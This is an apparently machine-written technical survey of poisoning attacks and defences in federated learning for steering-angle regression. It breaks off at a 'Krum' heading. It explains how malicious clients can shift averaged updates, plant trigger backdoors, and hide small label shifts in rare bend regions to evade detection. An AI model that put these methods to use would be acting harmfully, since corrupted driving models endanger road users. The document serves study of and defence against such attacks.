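# Defences against poisoned client updates in federated learning, and how well they hold up for safety-critical regression tasks

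## How federated learning works and how a client can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones, cars, hospitals or airlines. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new global model and repeats the process. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 with phones in mind. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) lists some later uses: next-word prediction on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models trained on several hospitals' medical records, and fraud detection across banks.

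The server cannot check the training data because it never sees them. A malicious client, one that an attacker controls, can therefore poison the model by sending an update that corrupts it for everyone who uses it. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many defences, such as replacing the average, capping the size of updates, spotting suspicious clients, and testing on data the server trusts. They built most of these for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Driving also depends on regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a speed, a distance or a time to collision, and even a small error in one part of that quantity's range can put a car in the wrong lane. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) note in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* that few published poisoning attacks target regression.

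### Steering angle as a regression task

The standard federated example is steering, where a neural network takes the colour image from a car's front camera and outputs a steering-wheel angle. *A Survey of Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes this task as a good fit for federated training, which saves communication and keeps the footage in the car. In the end-to-end systems that *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning* (2021) builds on, the label for each image is the human driver's steering angle at that moment, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Each car therefore labels its own data, and nobody else has a copy to check it against.

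Three formulas measure how wrong such a model is. For $n$ images with true angles $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

The three metrics are the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and its square root (RMSE). If a model's four predictions miss by 1, 1, 1 and 9 degrees, the MAE is 3 degrees. The MSE is 84/4 = 21, and the RMSE is about 4.6 degrees, which is higher than the MAE because squaring gives the largest miss much more weight. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE for the same set of errors.

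The same formulas serve as the loss, which training tries to minimise. Do, Nguyen and colleagues train steering models on squared error in *Lightweight Temporal Transformer Decomposition for Federated Autonomous Driving*. On the Udacity+ driving dataset, they report an RMSE of 0.212 and an MAE of 0.185 for plain federated averaging with a small single-image network. Their own network, which also takes the five previous frames and steering angles as input, reaches an RMSE of 0.107 and an MAE of 0.069. For the Carla simulator, they report an MAE of 0.119 and an RMSE of 0.072, but MAE cannot exceed RMSE for the same errors on the same scale, so that pair is best ignored. Garg and colleagues use absolute error for a related task, predicting the car's path as 17 points in space.

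All these scores come from recorded drives. Lian and López (2026) object in *FedE2E* that such open-loop scores miss how errors build up once the car acts on its own predictions. A wrong steering angle moves the car, so the next image is one that no human driver would have produced. Most federated steering work still reports only open-loop RMSE or MAE.

### One round of federated averaging

The server combines client updates using a formula called the aggregation rule. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard rule, federated averaging (FedAvg). The server starts round $t$ with parameters $w_t$, and the round runs as follows.

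1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of all the clients. Call this sample $S_t$. It sends $w_t$ to each of them.
2. Client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the parameters, one small batch of examples at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss. It makes $E$ passes over its data and ends with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends back its update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
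4. The server adds the weighted mean of the updates to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n_S = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

A car with 600 images therefore counts ten times as much as a car with 60. In the plain scheme, the server relies solely on the client's report of $n_k$, so a client can increase its weight by overstating this number.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks can work if the networks started training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks, each on a separate set of 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg relies on the second case, since every client in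 a round starts from $w_t$. The common start also makes it meaningful to compare clients' updates with one another, as most defences do.

McMahan and colleagues let clients do more computation between exchanges, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a method that sends one gradient step at a time. They also listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a real system, but treated the problem as beyond the scope of their paper.

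### What one client can do to a mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, took the problem up and showed how bad it is. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may send anything at all.) Take ten clients with equal weights. Nine are honest and their updates add up to $H$. The tenth wants the mean to equal some vector $U$ of its own choosing, so it sends $10U - H$:

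$$\frac{H + (10U - H)}{10} = U$$

The same proof applies to any fixed weights, so no linear combination of updates is robust to even one malicious client.

Suppose nine honest clients each propose changing a single parameter by +0.1, so that $H = 0.9$. An attacker who wants the model to move by −1 sends −10.9. Calculating this value requires knowing $H$, and Blanchard and colleagues assume attackers who see everyone's updates. An attacker who knows nothing about the other updates can still come close by sending −10, which moves the model by −0.91. The error shrinks as training settles and honest updates get smaller.

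Even a crude check would catch an update of −10.9 among nine of +0.1, because it is more than a hundred times as large as the others and points the opposite way. To avoid detection, the attacker has to send an update that looks ordinary, which moves the mean only slightly because it counts for just a tenth of it. Much of the contest between attacks and defences is over how much harm an attacker can do within that limit.

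### What the attacker controls and knows

Claims about a defence mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. Garg et al. and Blanchard et al. both assume that the server follows the protocol. Under that assumption, four things describe the attacker.

The share of clients the attacker controls matters most. Published attacks have assumed up to 25% and published defences up to 50%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) considers such shares unrealistic for consumer devices, because Google's keyboard has about a billion installations and an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. It regards shares such as 0.1% as practical for an attacker who corrupts data, and 0.01% for one who alters updates. This argument is good for phones and probably for a large fleet of private cars, but it does not apply to a federation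 of ten airlines, where a single bad member is already 10%. For such groups, the paper argues that contracts and professionally maintained software make tampering unlikely. That may be true, but it is a claim about the members rather than the aggregation rule.

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers' knowledge on a range from none to complete. Every client sampled for training receives the global model, so an attacker who controls a sampled client's software knows the model exactly. The attacker does not necessarily know the other clients' updates or which defence the server runs. An attacker who does know the defence can design an attack to get around it. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is the hardest test a defence can face.

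Malicious clients may also collude. One attacker may control all of them, or may create fake clients, which is known as a Sybil attack. Colluding clients can split a change that would look suspicious coming from one client into smaller parts, and their similar updates can look like a consensus.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker tampers with. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, for instance by changing the recorded steering angles, and then lets training run normally. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. Garg and colleagues note that model poisoning can reproduce any data-poisoning attack, since the attacker can always compute and send the update that the corrupted data would have produced. The reverse does not hold, so testing a defence only against data poisoning leaves out the stronger form of attack. Data poisoning still matters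 because it doesn't require breaking into the training software and its updates come from real training. Of all the possible combinations, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two realistic in production: an attacker who corrupts data in advance without seeing the model, and one who sees the model and alters updates during training.

### Untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the global model worse in general. For example, a malicious client in a car fleet might send updates that increase the loss until the model steers badly on every road. This raises the clean error, which is the average error on ordinary, untampered test data, so a server that tests its model has a fair chance of noticing.

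A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs or outputs. For example, the attacker might want the model to steer too little whenever the correct steering angle is 15 to 25 degrees to the left (a label region, in regression terms). The car still drives as before on straight roads and right-hand bends. If few test images show left-hand bends that sharp, the clean error barely changes.

A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the error appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In a driving backdoor built by Garg and colleagues, malicious clients pasted a red square into 30% of their images and bent the last five points of the recorded path to the right, to teach the model to turn right when the square appeared. They left the other 70% of the images unaltered, which kept the model accurate on normal roads and the updates close to ordinary ones. Shejwalkar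 and colleagues distinguish artificial triggers, which someone must add to the scene, from semantic triggers, such as cars with stripes in the background. Semantic triggers occur naturally, so no one has to alter the input when the model is in use.

Authors categorise attacks differently. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat backdoors as separate from targeted attacks, and they define every kind of attack by which inputs the model misclassifies. Misclassification has no exact meaning when the model predicts a steering angle.

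### How many malicious clients a round contains

The share of malicious clients in the federation is not the share in any given round, because the server draws a new sample each time. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues there are 40 clients, 4 of them malicious, and the server draws 10 at random in each of 30 rounds. On average a round contains 10 × 4/40 = 1 malicious client. The probability of exactly $j$ is

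$$P(j) = \frac{\binom{4}{j}\binom{36}{10-j}}{\binom{40}{10}}$$

| Malicious clients among the 10 | Probability | Expected rounds out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 21.4% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

About one round in four contains two or more bad updates. If an attacker holds 10% of the clients, a defence that can absorb two bad updates in ten but not three will be overwhelmed in about one round in 24, even though its limit is twice the attacker's share. Over 30 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 72%. One may be enough, because Garg and colleagues observe that a backdoor that gets past the defence once is present in the model that every client receives afterwards.

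In a large fleet, each malicious client carries less weight. If 0.1% of a million cars are malicious and the server draws 1,000 per round, a round still contains one malicious client on average, and about a quarter of rounds still contain two or more. But each of them now has a thousandth of the total weight instead of a tenth. Results from a simulation with 40 clients are therefore more informative about a small consortium than about a car maker's whole fleet.

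### Who trains driving models this way

The main users of federated learning in transport are researchers. In *From Pilot to Production*, a 2026 conference abstract, Solooki reports that most federated learning in transport is at the pilot stage and rarely reaches production across a fleet. Solooki works for a company that sells federated-learning software and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but other evidence supports it. *Always Evolving* (2026), a review of 61 studies of federated and reinforcement learning on industrial embedded systems, found that 66% were simulations and only 18% involved deployment on hardware. In Sweden, AI Sweden's *Federated fleet learning* project with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact ran from 2023 to March 2026, and a small successor in the same field, Vinnova's *DART2*, is due to finish in June 2027. The models are immature as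 well. When Lian and López tested federated models' driving in a simulator, their method had a success rate of 24.7% with a single exchange between clients and server, about four points better than the previous best.

At least one production system exists, though its structure is quite unlike a fleet of cars. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, a company post from October 2024, describes a platform that had by then run for more than a year and produced a dozen models, including one that identifies the path a vehicle takes and one that predicts trajectories. Its clients are two training systems that keep data within national borders, and its server is in Japan. The server takes an update from one client at a time instead of using FedAvg, so a robust average would have no set of updates to combine.

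## What changes when the model predicts a number instead of a class

When a model predicts a number, an attacker who falsifies a label controls both the size and the direction of the error. A steering angle of 20 degrees can be recorded as 19, 15 or −20, whereas a mislabelled stop sign has to become another sign from a fixed list. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) measured how much damage this freedom can add. They scaled house prices to run from 0 to 1 and poisoned a fifth of the training data. An attack adapted from classification, which gave each poisoned house the price $1 - y$ instead of $y$, produced a model with an MSE of 0.054. Pushing the false price to 0 or 1 raised the MSE to 0.172. An attack that could also fine-tune the prices, and that aimed to increase the error on held-out houses, raised it to 0.369.

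Small shifts are also useful to an attacker because they are hard to detect. Anyone can see that a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is mislabelled, but nobody can tell from a photograph of a bend whether the driver held the wheel at 19 degrees or 17. A badly calibrated sensor or a different driver could produce the same gap.

The success of an attack is also harder to define. With a classifier, a tester counts how many inputs end up in the attacker's chosen class, and some backdoor detectors try each class in turn as the possible target. A regression model has no classes, so the tester has to choose how large an error counts as a success. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, counted a predicted dose of the blood thinner warfarin as acceptable if it fell within 20% of the correct dose. Adding 2% of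 poisoned data raised the median model's mean absolute error by 29% and cut the number of acceptable doses by 21%.

Most federated defences were built for classifiers and have not had to handle these problems. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) note in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* that someone attacking a regression model usually tries to push its output in a particular direction.

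### How a shifted label changes the gradient

A client's update is built from gradients, so the effect of a false label depends on the loss function. Take one example with label $y$ and prediction $\hat{y}$, and call the error $r = \hat{y} - y$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the model's parameters $w$ is

$$\nabla_w (\hat{y} - y)^2 = 2r\,\nabla_w \hat{y}$$

If the attacker shifts the label by $\delta$, the error becomes $r - \delta$ and the gradient becomes

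$$2(r - \delta)\,\nabla_w \hat{y}$$

With squared-error loss, an attacker who shifts the target value by $\delta$ changes the gradient by $-2\delta\,\nabla_w \hat{y}$, so a 40-degree shift changes it twenty times as much as a 2-degree shift.

For absolute error, the gradient after the shift is

$$\nabla_w |\hat{y} - y - \delta| = \operatorname{sign}(r - \delta)\,\nabla_w \hat{y}$$

Only the sign of the gradient depends on the label shift $\delta$. If the model's prediction is 1 degree too high, raising the label by either 2 or 40 degrees reverses the gradient without changing its size.

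Under squared error, poisoning that shifts target values by a large amount is powerful, but it produces a large gradient that a limit on update size might catch. A small shift produces a gradient close to an honest one. Under absolute error, a small shift has as much effect as a large one, provided it exceeds the model's existing error. This applies to single steps of plain gradient descent. With optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, the size of the update depends less closely on the size of the shift.

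A model trained on squared error settles on the mean of the labels for a given kind of input, and one trained on absolute error settles on the median. Suppose honest labels for one kind of bend are normally distributed around the true angle with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and an attacker shifts 20% of the labels by a fixed amount. If the model is flexible enough to fit that bend separately, its prediction moves as follows.

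| Shift in the poisoned labels | Change under squared error | Change under absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.40 degrees | 0.39 degrees |
| 5 degrees | 1.00 degrees | 0.80 degrees |
| 40 degrees | 8.00 degrees | 0.96 degrees |

Absolute error defends very well against the 40-degree shift but barely helps against the 2-degree one, because a shift smaller than the noise moves the median almost as far as the mean.

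Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, worked well against one poisoning attack but poorly in a test of another. Müller and colleagues tested it against an attack that flips labels to the far end of their permitted range. With 2% of the warfarin data poisoned, the Huber model's MAE rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, while that of most other linear models rose by about 30%. Jagielski and colleagues used carefully placed points that resembled the clean data, and in one test Huber regression had 3.28 times the MSE of the undefended model. Their attack chose the inputs as well as the labels, and Huber loss limits the influence of the error $r$ on the gradient but not that of the other factor, $\nabla_w \hat{y}$, which depends on the input. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, add that when outliers are correlated, the trained model often fits them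 better than it fits the real data, so limiting the influence of badly fitting points restrains the real data instead of the outliers.

### Label regions and regional error

A label region, such as 15 to 25 degrees to the left, can be any range of the continuous output. The regional error is the model's error on only those examples whose true output lies in that range. If the regions cover the whole output without overlapping, and region $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the test examples, then

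$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k p_k\,\text{MSE}_k$$

A region with few examples therefore has little effect on the total. Sharp bends are such a region in steering data, because cars mostly drive nearly straight and so most frames of an ordinary recording have labels near zero.

Suppose a steering model has an RMSE of 3 degrees everywhere, so its MSE is 9. Poisoning then adds a 5-degree bias in a region with 2% of the frames. If the bias is independent of the model's existing errors, and those average zero, the region's MSE becomes 9 + 25 = 34. The overall figures become

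$$\text{MSE} = 0.98 \times 9 + 0.02 \times 34 = 9.5 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{9.5} \approx 3.08$$

The overall RMSE rises by less than 3%, while the regional RMSE nearly doubles, from 3 to 5.8 degrees. The MAE is no more revealing, since it rises only from 2.39 to 2.45 degrees if the errors are normally distributed. The bias would have to reach almost 10 degrees to raise the overall RMSE by 10%.

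On a bend, holding the steering wheel 5 degrees off for two seconds at 54 km/h moves a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 15 to 1 about a metre sideways from its intended path. If the server monitors only the average error, a change from 3.00 to 3.08 would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between rounds. Measuring error by region would show the problem, though the estimates are noisier for regions with few test frames.

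Rare regions also take fewer mislabelled examples to poison. Suppose ten cars each have 1,000 frames, 20 of which show sharp left-hand bends. The nine honest cars supply 180 such frames. If the tenth car trains on 180 mislabelled ones, the attacker supplies half of the training data for that region with 1.8% of all frames. The same 180 frames would be a small share of the thousands that show straight roads.

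All regions share the model's parameters, which makes it harder for an attacker to change the output in only one of them. A linear model cannot change its output on sharp bends alone. A neural network has more freedom, but Wang, Li and colleagues, whose attack chooses which steering-label regions to poison, warn in *Bandit-based data poisoning attack against federated learning for autonomous driving models* that even a minor attack can disturb the model's other outputs and so reveal the attack.

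### Earlier defences for poisoned regression data

Several defences exist for regression when one party holds all the data. Most look for examples that the model fits badly. The best known is TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues designed for linear regression. It requires $n$, the number of clean examples, as an input.

1. Pick $n$ examples at random and fit a model to them.
2. Measure the model's error on every example, including those left out.
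3. Keep the $n$ examples with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

On data about warfarin doses, loans and house prices, TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in almost every case, and in one case on house prices the MSE was 6% lower. If $\rho$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, the best solution to TRIM's optimisation problem is guaranteed to have an MSE of at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times the clean model's loss, or 1.25 times when $\rho$ is 0.2. However, the algorithm may not find that solution, and the bound applies only to some subset containing a fraction $1-\rho$ of the clean examples. When $\rho$ is 2% or more, that subset could leave out an entire region containing 2% of the frames.

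TRIM's other weakness is that it needs $n$, which nobody knows in practice. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4% of three datasets and found that underestimating the poisoned share left poison in the data, while overestimating it threw out useful examples. Their variant, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses and compares the training losses. The loss drops steeply until the guess reaches the true share and then levels off, so iTrim picks the guess at that kink. On the warfarin data, iTrim reduced the median MAE from 11.07 to 8.51, compared with 8.49 without poisoning. But the kink appears because flipped labels have very large errors, so labels shifted by a few degrees would probably not produce a clear one.

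Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, proposed a defence called Proda that relies on lucky draws. It draws many small groups of $\gamma$ examples and fits a model to each. For each model it collects the $n$ closest examples and fits again, and finally it keeps the set with the lowest MSE. If a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, a group is entirely clean with probability $(1-p)^\gamma$. For the chance of having no clean group to fall below $\varepsilon$, Proda needs

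$$\beta = \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln\left(1 - (1-p)^\gamma\right)}$$

groups. With $p = 0.2$, $\gamma = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, that is 29 groups. But Wen and colleagues say that $\gamma$ should exceed the number of input features, since fewer points do not determine a linear model. With 88 features, $\gamma$ is at least 89 and Proda needs nearly five billion groups. Their own tests of the defence used between three and eight features.

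SEVER, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, examines gradients instead of errors. It trains a model, computes the gradient of each example, and finds the direction $v$ in which the gradients vary most. Each example gets the score

$$\tau_i = \left((g_i - \bar{g}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\bar{g}$ the average. SEVER removes some of the examples with the highest scores and trains again until it finds nothing more to remove. On a drug-design regression task with 10% of the data corrupted, it reached an MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other methods and 1.23 on clean data. The method relies on harmful examples having large gradients that point the same way. Under squared error, a small label shift changes the gradient only slightly, so a subtle attack spread over many examples may never produce a high score.

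DUTI, introduced in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018), finds suspect labels using a few examples that an expert has checked. It looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model agree with those examples, and flags every label in that set. It was designed partly to catch systematic errors, which are much harder to spot than outliers because the false labels agree with one another. DUTI can catch a consistent 5-degree shift on left-hand bends, for example, only if the trusted examples include such bends or the shift also affects the model's predictions on the examples they do include.

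### An attack that trades damage for stealth

The studies behind most of these defences assumed an attacker who wants as much damage as possible and does not mind being conspicuous. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested what happens when the attacker does mind. Their attacker chooses poisoned examples $D_p$ to maximise

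$$\alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) - (1 - \alpha)\,R(D_p)$$

Here $w^*$ are the parameters of the model trained on the clean and poisoned data together, $L$ is that model's error on clean validation data, and $R$ is the risk of detection. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about increasing the error, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ mostly about avoiding detection.

The risk term compares the poisoned examples with a model trained on clean data. If that model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, a single poisoned example at distance $r$ from its prediction has a risk proportional to

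$$(r - \sigma)^2 (r + \sigma)^2 = (r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

This is zero at $r = \pm\sigma$ and grows with the fourth power of the distance further out. A poisoned point is therefore hardest to detect one standard deviation from the correct answer, where many clean examples also lie. The attack starts from copies of clean examples and repeatedly adjusts their features and labels in the direction that improves the attacker's objective. It also rescales the two terms, because otherwise one dominates and the points jump from obvious outliers to harmless inliers.

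The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so the attack is not adaptive. It is also untargeted. The experiments covered four public datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | Linear, neural network |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | Linear, neural network |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | Linear |
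| Household energy use | 9,868 | 16 | Linear |

The neural networks were small, with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. The poisoned share ran from 0 to 45% in seven steps, and each result is an average over ten random splits of the data. Shares as high as 45% are unusual in this literature. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify them by arguing that sensors often come from a few suppliers and have the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort.

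They tested Huber regression, TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI, and scored each by how much it lowered the test error compared with using no defence. A negative score means the defence made the model worse. Even against the least stealthy attack ($\alpha = 1$), some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned and did harm above that. Against the stealthiest ($\alpha = 0.1$), most defences scored below zero. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except household energy use. On the loan data, the defences did worse overall for the neural network than for the linear model. However, stealthier attacks also did less damage to an undefended model, whose error fell as $\alpha$ fell.

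The TRIM defence can backfire. In one simulation, the clean data followed a straight line with noise, and TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points. Once the poisoned share passed about 24%, TRIM began to keep some poisoned points and discard clean ones, probably because the poison had pulled the fitted line so far that the clean points now had larger errors. In another example, where the poisoned points merely stayed within bounds, TRIM discarded several clean points and no poisoned ones, and its fitted line was further from the true line than that of a model with no defence.

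Two settings in the main experiments make the defences look worse than they might in practice. Defences that need a rejection rate removed 40% of the data at every level of poisoning, so when 10% was poisoned, at least three-quarters of what they removed was clean. Some of the negative scores must come from this loss of clean data. Proda used groups of five examples on datasets with 13 to 88 features, far below the minimum group size Wen and colleagues recommend, so its results are weak evidence against the method. Neither setting explains TRIM's failure in the simulation, where it had the correct number to remove.

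### BayesClean and its limits

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, that does not need to know the poisoned share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each input $x$ a predicted mean $\mu$ and a variance

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the labels, and the second is the uncertainty about the model's parameters, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. Poison that disagrees with the clean data raises the noise estimate and widens the band around the prediction. BayesClean accepts examples within $0.5\sigma_*$ of the mean, flags those between $0.5\sigma_*$ and $1.5\sigma_*$ for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments it rejected the flagged examples too. (The printed rule compares $|y|$ with $|\mu + 0.5\sigma_*|$, which taken literally would let through many labels shifted towards zero,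 but the text describes an interval around the prediction.)

BayesClean was competitive with the other defences against loud attacks at low levels of poisoning. It beat most of them once more than 20 to 30% of the data was poisoned, even when the attack was stealthy. DUTI also did well, helped by its trusted examples, but it performed poorly on Boston house prices, where it had only eight. On neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, though some scores remained negative.

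BayesClean discards a lot of honest data. Even with normally distributed noise and no poisoning, a band of half a standard deviation on either side of the mean excludes about 62% of the examples. BayesClean also uses the same noise estimate for all inputs, so if drivers vary more on sharp bends than on straight roads, it will discard a larger share of the honest frames from bends, which are already the scarcest. No one tested BayesClean against an attacker who knew how it worked, and such an attacker could place the poison just inside the band.

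All of these studies poison a central dataset rather than a federation. The high poisoning levels may still be relevant to federated learning, because an attacker with a tenth of the cars can supply half of the examples in a rare region. If the attacker shifts those labels by 5 degrees, a flexible model trained on squared error will be off by 2.5 degrees there. Its prediction is then midway between the honest and poisoned labels, so a rule based on distance from the prediction cannot separate them. This is an inference, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not measure regional error.

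A federated server could not run these defences unmodified, because they inspect individual examples and the server has only updates. If a car mislabels 20 of its 1,000 frames, the server receives one update that mixes the effect of those 20 with that of the other 980.

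## Replacing the average: median, trimmed mean and Krum

A single malicious client can shift the mean of the updates by any amount, so the earliest defences replace the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot shift far. The rest of federated averaging, including how clients train, stays the same.

A round has $n$ clients, of which $f$ are malicious. In a small example with $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, each client sends an update to a single parameter. The five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.04. A good rule should return a value close to 1.04 whatever the two malicious clients send. In a loud attack, both send 100, which raises the mean of all seven updates to 29.3. In a subtle attack, both send 0.9, the same value as one of the honest clients.

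### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

A real update is a long vector with one entry per parameter. The simplest robust rules handle each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them. For parameter $j$, the server sorts the $n$ values that the clients propose. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values and averages the rest:

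$$\text{trmean}_j = \frac{1}{n - 2b}\sum_{i \in U_j} x_{i,j}$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s value for parameter $j$, and $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values survive the cut. (The TRIM defence for regression has a similar name but discards training examples, not client values.)

Under the loud attack, the sorted list is 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 100, 100. The median is 1.1. With $b = 2$, the trimmed mean averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also gives 1.1. Both are a little above 1.04 because the two values of 100 shift the middle of the list upwards.

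The median tolerates any number of malicious clients below half, and the operator doesn't need to know how many there are. The trimmed mean has the same limit, but only if $b$ is at least $f$, so the operator has to estimate $f$ or set $b$ high. Both rules take little computation, since the server only sorts $n$ numbers for each parameter.

Yin and colleagues proved how close the trained parameters come to the best ones. If each client holds $N$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, the error of the trimmed mean is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

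$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The median has an extra term of $1/N$. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, no algorithm can beat the trimmed mean's rate. The term $1/\sqrt{nN}$ is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as more clients join. The term $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ is the attacker's contribution. If the attacker's share of clients stays the same, this term shrinks only when each client has more data, so a car maker can't reduce it by doubling its fleet. With 100 clients and 10% of them malicious, the two terms are equal.

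The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that their gradients are not too skewed or heavy-tailed. The guarantees are weaker for neural networks, which lack the strongly convex loss that linear regression with squared error usually has.

The rate above also omits the number of parameters, $d$. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the median and trimmed mean as simple and fast in low dimensions but notes that their dependence on $d$ is not optimal. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, assuming only that the honest gradients have bounded covariance, the error of both rules grows as $\sqrt{\alpha d}$, whereas the best known estimators achieve $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The difference is a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is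 1,000 for a network with a million parameters.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as one point in $d$-dimensional space. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\text{GM}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z - x_i\|$$

The same formula with squared distances would give the mean. Leaving the distances unsquared keeps a distant client from having more influence than a near one. With only one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it also returns 1.1 under the loud attack.

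There is no closed formula for the geometric median in general, so the server approximates it with Weiszfeld's algorithm:

1. Start from some estimate $v$, such as the mean.
2. Give each client a weight of $1/\|v - x_i\|$, with a small floor on the distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Replace $v$ with the weighted mean of the updates.
4. Repeat.

The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) stop after three repetitions. In the seven-client example, the estimate starts at the mean, 29.3, and three repetitions reduce it to 14.7, then 7.0, then 3.5, which is still far from 1.1. A server that stops this early needs a better starting point than the mean.

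Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, chose this rule because every repetition is a weighted average. It therefore works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result, not each client's update. The coordinate-wise median and Krum, in their usual form, need the individual updates. Pillutla and colleagues report that their method needs three times as much communication as plain averaging. It also requires malicious clients to follow the averaging protocol. They can send any vector they like, but no rule built from repeated averages is robust if they can also cheat during the averaging.

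The geometric median tolerates malicious clients with up to half of the total weight. If their share of the weight is $\theta$, then for any reference point, the distance from that point to the geometric median is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance from it to the farthest honest update. In the example $\theta = 2/7$, so the factor is 3.33. The honest update farthest from 1.04 is 0.16 away, so the result must be within 0.53 of 1.04 whatever the attacker sends.

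An earlier version, from *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), puts the clients into batches, averages the updates in each batch and takes the geometric median of the batch means. Averaging first reduces the noise, but Yin and colleagues point out that one malicious client can corrupt its whole batch. If the server pairs ten clients into five batches, three malicious clients in different pairs corrupt a majority of the batch means.

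Chen and colleagues apply their theorem to linear regression, and Pillutla and colleagues prove convergence for least-squares models that are linear in their parameters. Both proofs assume that data is identically distributed across clients, and they bound the overall error but not the error within a particular range of label values.

### Krum

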